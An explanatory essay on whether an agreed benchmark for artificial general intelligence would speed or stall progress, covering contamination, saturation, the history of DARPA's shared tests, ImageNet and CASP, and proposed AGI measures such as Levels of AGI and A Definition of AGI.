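# Agreed performance measures for general AI and their effect on progress

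## What would it mean to agree on a measure of general AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Several leading AI companies name it as their goal, and forecasters publish dates for its arrival, but researchers have no accepted test for it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that executives at OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia named no definition, test or threshold when they declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

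A consensus measure would be a benchmark or metric that most researchers, funders and forecasters accept as showing how close a system is to AGI. Some people expect such a measure to speed up research by giving everyone the same target. Others expect developers to optimize for the score until it is no longer a useful measure. The disagreement is partly about how benchmarks work and fail, and partly about what people would be agreeing to.

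### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide it into four parts: a problem to solve, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric that turns performance into a number, and a public leaderboard that ranks systems by that number. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The problem is to name the digit in each image. Developers train a system on the training images, then score it on the separate evaluation images. The metric is accuracy, the share of images that the system labels correctly. The best methods now reach about 99.87%, or 13 mistakes in 10,000 images, and researchers regard MNIST as essentially solved.

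The same calculation works for most benchmarks. Let f be the system, x an image and y the correct digit, and let the error ℓ be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Averaging over n evaluation images gives the error rate:

error rate = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Accuracy is one minus this figure.

A system's error rate on a set of test images of digits matters as an estimate of how it would do on new digits. Freiesleben and Zezulka give conditions that make this estimate sound. The developers must keep the test images out of training, and there must be enough of these images, drawn independently from the same population as the digits the system will meet later. Even then, the score covers one dataset and one problem, so anyone who reads it as progress in machine vision has to defend further assumptions. With general intelligence, the difficulty starts at the sampling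 step, because nobody has a list of everything a human can do from which to draw tasks at random.

### How a benchmark loses its value

Developers train language models on text from much of the internet. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt points out that evaluators therefore neither know nor control what data a model was trained on. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in that data.

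In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) produced this effect deliberately by training small language models on text that included between zero and 3,162 copies of a competition mathematics test. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored near the baseline. At about 100 copies, scores jumped to the ceiling. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to the level of models that had never seen the test. Because these models had almost no mathematical ability to begin with, it is unusually clear that memory raised their scores. In a large model that can do some of the mathematics, skill and memory would both raise the score and be harder to separate.

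OpenAI found this problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults from public code repositories that the industry used as a standard test of programming ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company probed could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks. It compares this to giving students the exam questions in advance. Proving that a model has not seen the test material is also hard. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a paper by sceptics of machine intelligence, cites a review of 55 studies which concluded that no method of detecting contamination is consistently reliable.

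Saturation is the point at which top systems score so high that a benchmark no longer tells them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, require two things: the leading models must be statistically indistinguishable, and their scores must be near the highest level that the benchmark seems to allow. If the leaders bunch together well below that ceiling, the authors speak of stagnation instead. They measure the bunching by taking the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, dividing it by the gap's standard error to get R, and computing

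saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index runs from 0 to 1. Its standard error uses the square root of the number of questions as the test's effective size, to stop very large tests from dominating. A test of 2,500 questions therefore has an effective size of 50. If the best model scores 90% on that test, the index is about 0.90 when the fifth-best scores 88% and about 0.02 when the fifth-best scores 75%. Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they studied. They add that saturation can be good news, because if every leading model excels on a valid test, AI can now do the task it measures.

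The highest achievable score on a test is often below 100%, because test-makers make mistakes. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models often failed and judged 59.4% of them materially flawed, mostly because the automatic checks rejected correct solutions. That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved everything else would score around 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

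Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about British monetary policy in 1975, and the popular wording is usually traced to *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities. The law covers more than contamination, because a developer can raise a system's score without improving the underlying ability and without ever seeing the test. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of image classifiers that recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. A system that relies on the grass scores well on a test of ordinary farm photographs, so a developer who selects for the score also selects for the shortcut.

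These failures can appear quickly. After giving up on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as its successor. The leading models' pass rate on the new test's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the test, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least a tenth of the test. Some checks were too lenient and accepted incomplete fixes. The flaws had been there from the start, so this isn't purely a case of Goodhart's law, but developers and customers had been treating the score as a measure of programming ability.

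### Agreement on a definition, a test or a passing score

Agreeing on a measure of AGI can mean agreeing on what the term refers to, which test to use, or what result counts as passing. People can agree on any one of these without agreeing on the others.

Even the companies trying to build AGI define it differently. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's definition, which refers to "economically valuable work", with Google DeepMind's, which refers to "most cognitive tasks". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, treats AGI as a family of related concepts. People can agree completely on the facts and still disagree about definitions. In 2023 a research team wrote that it had seen "sparks" of general intelligence in an early leading model. According to *Definitional alignment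 before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed about what the model could do but argued over whether that counted as general intelligence.

The science writer George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI came with the first large language models because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. Another test result would do little to settle this disagreement, because Agüera y Arcas is judging systems by the breadth of what they can do and Bach by how efficiently they learn.

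People can agree on a test without agreeing on what score counts as a pass. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments whose rules an AI system has to work out without instructions. The AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. People who accept the test still have to agree on which set-up counts. Even if they chose the higher-scoring one, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, cautions that saturating it would not prove that a system is AGI.

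Even researchers who use the same test scores can disagree about how to combine them. In a 2025 proposal, Hendrycks and colleagues scored AI systems in ten domains, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and averaged the results into a single AGI percentage. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses the same ten scores but rejects the average. A system that scores 100% in five domains and 0% in the other five averages 50%, as does a system that scores 50% in all ten. Whether the two are equally close to AGI depends on what "AGI" means, which can't be settled by measurement.

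A passing condition can also exist without a fixed test. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series, holds that AGI will be here once people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) adopts this as its method, with new tests introduced as systems master the old ones. Contamination is less of a worry under such a rule, but there is no percentage score, and people may disagree about how hard the test-makers have tried to find such tasks.

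What people need to agree on depends on how they will use the measure. Developers who want to know which of them is ahead need only a common test. A forecaster who wants to know whether AGI arrived by 2030 also needs a passing score to serve as the resolution criterion, the exact condition under which a forecasting question counts as having come true. Benchmarks are better suited to the developers' purpose. Hardt notes that rankings of models have often carried over from one dataset to another, but the scores, which a passing mark for AGI would depend on, have not.

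### Why agreement might bring AGI sooner

The argument that an agreed measure would speed up progress starts with making progress easier to see. Google DeepMind's *Measuring progress toward AGI* argues that when it is unclear how to measure general intelligence, it is hard for people to tell how close it is, for researchers to communicate progress and for policymakers to govern it. An agreed measure would give outsiders a number to follow instead of a vague impression of progress.

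Visible progress then guides what researchers work on. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* says that benchmarks make performance an explicit target for optimisation, and suggests that some weaknesses of current AI may persist partly because no strong benchmark exists for them. Its example is continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills over a long period. This is plausible, but the weakness could also explain the missing benchmark, because it is hard to build a good test for a skill that no system has.

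Visible progress may also attract money. Hardt observes that technology executives quote their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to shareholders. An agreed AGI score would presumably influence them more. But Musser writes that the term AGI has already steered trillions of dollars in investment without an agreed measure. If investors already fund AGI without one, adding it may not attract much more money, and the scores can disappoint investors as well as excite them.

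According to this argument, more research effort and more investment would bring AGI sooner, and forecasters would predict earlier dates. The argument could still hold if only one of these increases occurred, but in either case it depends on the assumption that work which raises the score also raises general ability.

A forecast for AGI can change because the definition of AGI changed, even if expected progress did not. A forecaster might expect AI to pass a certain battery of tests by 2030 and to do nearly all paid work by 2045. If everyone agrees that "AGI" means passing the tests rather than doing nearly all paid work, the forecaster's date for AGI moves 15 years earlier, though they still expect the same events at the same times. An agreed measure can change what happens in the world, what people work on, or only what the word refers to, and a headline about shorter timelines may reflect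 any of these.

### Why agreement might stall progress

The opposing argument accepts that a shared measure directs effort, but concludes that this can hold back progress. Developers work on whatever raises the score. Approaches that do badly on the test at first, or that aim at something outside it, lose funding, students and places at conferences. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites Koch and Peterson, who in 2024 described benchmarking as an "epistemic monoculture" that favours particular tasks and pushes other goals aside. Contamination and shortcuts also inflate scores, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how the apparent rate of progress on a benchmark then no longer matches real progress on the skill. If the favoured approach reaches its limit, the score may hide this for some time, and few people will have an alternative ready.

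The last step in the argument is the most doubtful. A field in which everyone pursues the same idea may progress very quickly while that idea keeps working, so monoculture is harmful only if general intelligence needs something that the favoured approach cannot provide. Some critics also want to keep benchmarks. *Position* calls them indispensable infrastructure, and Hardt accepts nearly every complaint against them but still holds that they drove the field forward.

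Defenders of shared measures can also reply that researchers should replace a test when it stops being useful. Sarma and colleagues recommend a steady supply of new assessments and advise against searching for a definitive benchmark. This deals with much of the contamination but makes agreement harder. They report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and with each replacement researchers have to decide again which test to trust and how to compare new scores with old ones. If the field needs five years to agree on a measure of AGI, the measure could saturate before they agree.

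### What evidence can test each step

No one can observe the same world both with and without an agreed measure, so the available evidence bears on separate steps of the two arguments.

| Evidence | Step it can test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| History of earlier shared benchmarks | Whether a visible score speeds up research on a task | The tasks were far narrower than general intelligence |
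| Formal models of leaderboard competition | Whether developers gain more by raising the score than by raising ability | The answer depends on the assumptions about costs and rewards |
| Interviews with researchers, and studies of what developers publish and submit | Whether a score changes what people work on, and whether approaches narrow | People may not know, or may not admit, how far a ranking sways them |
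| Investment records and market reactions | Whether a visible score attracts money | New scores usually arrive together with new products |
| The record of ARC-AGI | Both arguments, on a test that aims at generality | It is a single case, and it never became a consensus measure |
| Forecasting questions with exact resolution criteria | Whether forecasts move, and whether the expected events or the wording moved them | News about AI moves forecasts at the same time |

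Both camps are more confident than the evidence on researchers' own habits warrants. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), an interview study of computer scientists, notes that shared tasks and scoreboards can rapidly focus collective effort, but that few studies have looked at how researchers use leaderboards in everyday practice.

The hardest step in the argument to test is that more effort would bring AGI sooner. A rising score on the agreed measure cannot confirm this, because scores would also rise if the opposing argument were correct. To tell which is right, researchers need a second sign of ability that developers were not aiming at, such as performance on new tasks or usefulness in ordinary work.

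## Did shared benchmarks speed up earlier AI research?

In 1986 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began to require that every speech and language system it funded be scored by a neutral body on the same test data. This policy and the contests that followed it are the best historical evidence on whether an agreed measure speeds up research. Error rates fell substantially on several tasks, though it is harder to show that the shared tests caused the drop. Targets chosen because they seemed to require general intelligence have a much poorer record.

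### Why DARPA began to fund by test score

DARPA couldn't tell which research was working. In the 1960s it had given AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions, and the results fell far short of what researchers had predicted. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, complained in 1969 that people in speech recognition behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". Laboratories tested their systems on their own examples, so funders had to rely on the researchers' own accounts of their progress. From 1975 to 1986 the US government funded almost no research on speech recognition or machine translation.

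Orr and Kang's *AI as a Sport* (2024) credits the revival to Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager. Under his method, which researchers came to call the common task framework, DARPA defined each task in detail and chose a numerical measure of success. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, ran the tests. Wayne's *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (1991) describes the tasks. Speech systems transcribed recordings of people reading commands aloud and of people asking about flights in their own words. Text systems filled in a database form with facts from Navy messages and, later, news reports. DARPA was already planning to replace the read-aloud recordings with harder ones.

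Researchers complained that being tested was like being back in first grade, but they were soon scoring their own systems every hour. Some laboratories, including AT&T, joined the tests without DARPA funding. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how benchmarks have since grown from a tool for funding decisions into the main way that machine learning researchers judge new methods.

The shared tests therefore helped research partly by restoring its funding. AGI developers already have plenty of funding, so an agreed measure would have to speed up their work mainly by showing which ideas succeed.

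### Where error rates fell

The longest series of results comes from face recognition. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)*, many papers before 1993 reported accuracy above 95%, usually on images of fewer than 50 people. Accuracy measured on one collection could fall sharply on another. Orr and Kang report that in the early 1960s two Bell Labs researchers gathered 1,800 handwritten characters from 50 people and tested another team's recognition method on them. The method scored 19.6%, compared with the 78.4% the other team had reported.

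The FERET programme aimed to make face recognition results comparable. A counter-drug office in the Defense Department funded it with more than $6.5 million between 1993 and 1998. The programme awarded five research contracts, collected 14,126 photographs of 1,199 people, and tested systems on larger and larger sets of faces.

A face recognition system scores how similar two photographs are and accepts them as the same person if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine matches. To compare systems fairly, testers set the threshold so that one impostor in 1,000 is accepted, then count how many genuine matches the system rejects. *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics* (Jackson, 2007) reports that 79 of every 100 genuine matches were rejected in 1993, 54 in 1997, and 20 in 2002. In 2006, four systems each rejected no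 more than two per 100.

The error rate fell by only about a third in the first four years of shared testing, but by 90% or more in the last four. By then NIST had set developers a goal of cutting errors tenfold and had given them a large set of practice images. Better cameras may have helped too. Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues (2009), in *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Experimental Results*, report that faces in the sharpest 2006 photographs had about 400 pixels between the eyes, compared with 75 in the visa photographs NIST used in 2002. The gains also depended on easy conditions. Phillips, Grother and Micheals (2011), in *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition*, report that errors fell by a factor of 1,000 over twenty years, but only for frontal photographs in studio-like light.

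ImageNet had a slow start. Fei-Fei Li's team, first at Princeton and then at Stanford, collected 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. From 2010 the team ran an annual contest on a smaller set of 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories. A system had five guesses per image and made an error if all five were wrong. The winning system's error rate was about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011, when fewer teams entered. Li later wrote that she had begun to wonder whether the project had failed, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

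In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in the ImageNet contest. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. AlexNet's design was similar to that of networks the computer scientist Yann LeCun had built in the 1990s to read handwriting, but it was about a thousand times larger and ran on graphics chips. Neural networks won every later contest. The winning error rate fell to about 7% in 2014, 3.6% in 2015 and 2.3% in 2017, the contest's last year.

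Progress on protein folding took longer still. Every two years since 1994, biologists have held a contest called CASP, in which entrants predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. The organisers use proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so entrants can't look up the answers. They score each prediction from 0 to 100 by how much of it lies close to the measured shape, and treat about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result. For about a decade the best teams scored around 40 on the hardest proteins. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold raised this to nearly 60 in 2018. Its successor reached 87 in 2020, with a median of 92 across all the proteins in the contest.

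### Why sharing data, code and a score might speed up a field

The statistician Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, argues that a field speeds up when researchers freely share their data and working code and also compete on a common benchmark. He calls this combination frictionless reproducibility.

Suppose a team reports a new best result. Another researcher downloads the team's code and data and repeats the experiment within minutes. They change one part of the method, run it again, and see from the score whether the change helped. If it did, they publish the new code for others to build on. More people can take part because each attempt takes so little work, and nobody has to spend weeks finding out whether a reported result is real.

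Donoho also considers what happens when one ingredient is missing. Without shared data, as in much clinical research, outsiders can't repeat the work. Without a challenge, researchers have no common number to improve, and their efforts scatter. Without shared code, as in the Netflix Prize, contestants can see who is winning but can't build on the winning method.

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could make its film recommendations 10% more accurate, and released 100 million customer ratings for contestants to use. Orr and Kang report that more than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part, and that a winner emerged after nearly three years. Teams often merged to combine their methods, and the winner was an alliance of three teams whose system combined 104 algorithms. Netflix never used the winning system, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By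 then the company had also moved into streaming, where it could see what customers actually watched, so predicting their ratings mattered less. Netflix did adopt two methods from an earlier stage of the contest.

Donoho's evidence comes mostly from comparing fields, and fields that share everything also differ from the rest in other ways. Face recognition also fits his account poorly, because errors fell about fortyfold between 1993 and 2006 even though contestants could keep their code secret. Sharing code may speed up progress, but a field can make large gains without it.

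The leading AI companies keep most of their training data and code secret. If they agreed on a measure of AGI, they would have a common challenge without the sharing that Donoho thinks makes challenges so productive. They would learn that a rival had found something better, but would often have to work out for themselves what it was.

### Why reused test sets kept working

A test score reliably estimates ability only if the developer's choices do not depend on the test. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that a team breaks this condition as soon as it changes its model in response to an earlier score. Scores can then keep rising while real performance stays the same.

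The effect can be large even when nobody sees the answers. Someone could submit 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Most sets would score within about one percentage point of 50%, and the luckiest would score about 51.6%. They could then reverse all the answers in every set that scored below half and take a majority vote of all the sets on each question. The sets would now be right about 50.4% of the time on average, and these small advantages would add up across 1,000 sets, making the majority right on about 60% of the questions. On new questions, a majority vote of random guesses would still score 50%.

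Machine learning researchers spent decades reusing test sets in ways that the theory warns against. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt writes that statisticians would have locked the test sets in a vault, but researchers put them on the internet. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they should have failed by the usual rules.

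The evidence suggests that reusing test sets did little harm. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. Contestants could repeatedly check their scores on one hidden test set, but the final ranking came from a second set that the organisers used only once. Scores should have dropped on the second set if contestants had been fitting their systems to the first, but the study found little sign of this. Researchers who re-ran old image benchmarks with new pictures also found that the better models mostly stayed ahead. Hardt describes a stricter test using ImageNot, a dataset that its creators made as different from ImageNet as they could while matching its size. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

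One likely reason is that researchers were choosing between general network designs, not trying to extract the answers, and a design that helps with one large set of images will often help with another. Hardt attributes much of the success to luck and doubts that it will continue. One reason is contamination. Another is that a single language model now handles many tasks, so ranking these models means combining the results. Hardt points out that adding a weak model to the comparison can then change the order of the leaders. A measure of AGI would almost certainly combine many tasks, so its rankings might not be as stable as those of image benchmarks.

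### Targets that seemed to need general intelligence

Chess was the most famous early target. In the 1950s some of the founders of AI thought that a program able to play it well would have captured something central to human thought. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) note in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that chess also became a field of Cold War competition and a stand-in for national technological achievement. It made a good benchmark because it had fixed rules, a precise rating scale and plenty of strong human opponents. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue could only play chess. It ran on special-purpose chips that could examine about 200 million positions a second, and it judged those positions with rules its designers had tuned for the game. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained that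 year that the field had approached chess as if geneticists had spent decades breeding fruit flies to race.

The Loebner Prize, which ran from 1991 to 2019, rewarded programs for imitating human conversation. Judges exchanged typed messages with people and with programs, and the program that seemed most human won a small annual prize. Nobody won the $100,000 grand prize. Entrants did well with jokes, changes of subject and large stocks of prepared replies. A handful of judges assessed the programs once a year, so entrants had no quick way to find out whether a change had improved their program. The last winner, in 2019, was Mitsuku, a chatbot that worked mainly from rules its author had written by hand. That year OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs. GPT-2 came out of research on predicting text, and the prize played no part in its development.

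The Hutter Prize, which the AI researcher Marcus Hutter launched in 2006, was much closer to the research that led to modern language models. Contestants compress a fixed extract from Wikipedia into as few bytes as possible. To do this well, a program has to predict the text. If it gives probability p to the character that actually comes next, it can store that character in about −log₂ p bits, so the whole text takes

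total bits ≈ −[log₂ p(x₁) + log₂ p(x₂) + … + log₂ p(xₙ)]

where each probability takes account of the text so far. A character that the program expected with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and one that it expected with probability 1/32 costs five. Developers train language models to minimise essentially the same sum.

Even so, the prize had little influence on language models. Hutter had picked a good target, but his rules excluded the large models that went on to make the most progress on it. The rules count the size of the decompression program as part of the total and forbid graphics chips. A language model with a billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two gigabytes, twice the size of the text that contestants have compressed since 2020. A contestant could train a network during decompression instead, but the limits on computing power and time keep such networks small. The winning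 total fell by only about 5% between 2020 and 2024, from 117 million bytes to 111 million.

These targets failed in different ways. Chess programmers reached theirs without getting much closer to general intelligence. Loebner contestants had a noisy score that they could raise with tricks, and Hutter contestants could not use the resources that the best approach needed. A system that met the targets for speech recognition, face recognition or protein folding was useful even if it showed nothing about general intelligence.

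ImageNet is a partial exception, because few people needed a program that could tell a thousand kinds of object apart. But its winners used a method that also worked on other tasks. A neural network learns from examples, so researchers could retrain the same design on medical scans or street scenes, whereas Deep Blue's knowledge of chess was of no use outside chess. This suggests that a benchmark does more for general ability when programs have to learn the task from data than when entrants can build in the answers by hand.

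### How much credit belongs to the benchmarks?

Data, computing power and contests all grew over the same years, so we can't tell from falling error rates which of them caused the improvement. Donoho estimates that the world's computing capacity is perhaps 10,000 times greater than at the start of the smartphone era. According to Understanding AI, LeCun could not have trained a network of AlexNet's size in the early 1990s, because the chips were too slow and he had too few images. Errors barely changed in 2011, even though the ImageNet contest was already running. CASP had been running for more than twenty years before its large jump in accuracy, and AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured for other purposes. A shared benchmark was not enough to produce rapid progress in either field.

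ImageNet was a training set as well as a test. Its images would have helped developers of neural networks even without a leaderboard, so some of its success is evidence for collecting data rather than for agreeing on a score. A test of AGI would probably rely on tasks that developers had never seen, so it would give them a score to aim at but little data to train on.

The contest did change researchers' minds. In 2012 most specialists in computer vision regarded neural networks as obsolete. A ten-point gain on a test they already accepted was hard to dismiss, and within months Google had paid $44 million for the company AlexNet's creators formed. Koch and Peterson worry that benchmarking makes a field more uniform, but here a benchmark let an unfashionable method beat the most widely used ones. Donoho thinks other methods could have produced the same improvement in 2012, and that neural networks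 like AlexNet drew the investment because AlexNet got there first. If he is right, the contest sped up the field but also set its direction partly by chance.

People also remember the contests that worked, but most of the thousands that have been held left little trace. Raji and colleagues cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that many researchers had competed to build the best classifier of irises or mushrooms, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. A fairer test of the claim that benchmarks sped up research would look beyond histories of the famous cases. It would start with every benchmark launched in a given year, including the forgotten ones, and compare later progress on those tasks with progress on similar tasks that had no benchmark.

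This history is hard to apply to AGI mainly because the clearest successes had narrow tasks. Raji and colleagues argue that the common task framework was meant for practical, tightly scoped problems such as speech recognition, and that researchers stretched it too far when they began to treat benchmarks as measures of vision or language understanding in general. A speech recognition developer can check whether a test is good by trying the system on new recordings from its intended users. Nobody has specified which uses would fairly check a test of general understanding. Raji and colleagues do not address AGI, but a test of AGI would have to cover vision, language and much more.

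## Which measures of general AI have been proposed, and has any won agreement?

Researchers have proposed many measures of general AI, but none has won general agreement. Most require human-level performance. The measures differ in which people they compare an AI system with, which tasks they use and who does the scoring, and these choices can change whether a system counts as general AI. Two executives said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, which was true under some of the proposals but not others.

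The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, but few people noticed. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an essay from the Chinese business press, describes how other researchers came up with the term again while looking for a book title, and settled on it in 2002. By then people called chess programs and spam filters AI, and the group wanted a name for machines with general ability. Shane Legg suggested the term. He later co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, and helped write two well-known definitions.

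### From a formula to a scale

Legg's first definition was mathematical. In 2007 he and Marcus Hutter, who had launched the text-compression prize a year earlier, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that takes actions and receives rewards. Their formula adds up its results across every environment that a computer could simulate:

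intelligence of agent π = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

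Nobody can calculate this sum, because there are infinitely many environments and no general procedure can find the shortest program for each. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe later proposed a practical version, which the AGI Society lists among the serious attempts at a general measure. It scores agents on a sample of computer-generated environments and works for agents of very different ability and speed. Researchers would still need a human score on the same environments to say that a machine had reached human level.

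In 2023 Legg and other Google DeepMind researchers instead compared AI systems with people. Their paper, *Levels of AGI*, rates a system by how many kinds of task it can do and how well it does them. This separates Deep Blue, which was very strong at chess alone, from early language models, which could do many kinds of task but not well. The lowest level of general AI is "emerging", roughly the ability of an unskilled person. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The "expert" level requires reaching the 90th percentile of skilled adults, "virtuoso" requires the 99th, and "superhuman" requires outperforming everyone.

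The DeepMind researchers fixed neither the list of tasks nor the share a system has to pass, so its rating depends on the tester's choices. Suppose a tester picks ten tasks, and a system reaches the 95th percentile of skilled adults on four of them, the 60th on three and the 20th on three. If the tester requires a system to pass more than half the tasks, this one is competent, because it at least matches the median skilled adult on seven, but it is not expert, because it reaches that bar on only four. If the tester requires eight, the same system is only emerging.

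*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, which audits several definitions of AGI, credits *Levels of AGI* with stating in advance what generality means and with grading a system's autonomy separately. But it describes the framework as a set of requirements for future tests, none of which can be run yet. The framework doesn't specify who would certify results or how to appeal them. *Levels of AGI* was also written by employees of a company whose own systems would be rated. Todd's April 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?* notes that a 2025 update of *Levels of AGI* still placed AI at the emerging level.

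Google DeepMind tried to supply the missing tests in March 2026 with *Measuring progress toward AGI*, which lists ten abilities: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (such as knowing how much one knows), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would first give an AI system a wide range of tasks for each ability, keeping the tasks secret from developers. They would then give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults and work out where the system falls in the human range for each ability, producing a ten-part profile.

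Many of the tests did not exist yet. DeepMind identified the five abilities for which good tests were scarcest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. It then offered $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle for new tests of these abilities and gave entrants a month to design them. DeepMind promised $10,000 to each of the top two entries for each ability and $25,000 to each of the four best overall.

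DeepMind had also changed the comparison group. *Levels of AGI* compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, while the new framework compares it with adults in general. For example, most adults in an English-speaking country can't translate Japanese into English, so even a poor translation program would beat nearly everyone in a representative sample, but it would rank near the bottom among professional translators. Two testers with the same results could therefore disagree about whether the program had reached human level if they used different comparison groups.

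### How ten domains become one percentage

The most detailed proposal is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), by 33 researchers and technologists, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims. The paper defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory over about a century by giving people many different tests and finding which scores tended to rise and fall together. They treated each cluster of scores as a sign of a shared ability.

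Hendrycks and colleagues divide intelligence into ten domains worth 10 points each, so the total is a percentage. They applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the spelling mistakes in a text | 6 | 10 |
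| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone introduced yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
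| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read a passage quickly; react to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain score is itself a sum of smaller scores. On-the-spot reasoning has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for understanding what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to feedback. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10, with 2 points for induction, none for adapting to feedback and full points for the rest.

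GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where the researchers gave GPT-4 zero because it could not process images or sound. Another 17 came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. Long-term memory storage did not improve. The researchers call its absence perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI, since a system without it has to learn the same context again in every conversation. They recommend publishing all ten scores because the total can hide such a gap, a problem that *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* also raises.

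The method has no fixed dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues specify types of tasks, give examples, and invite people to grade AI systems by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, and the researchers also advise graders to reword questions. But two careful graders can reach different total scores, and nobody has the authority to choose between them.

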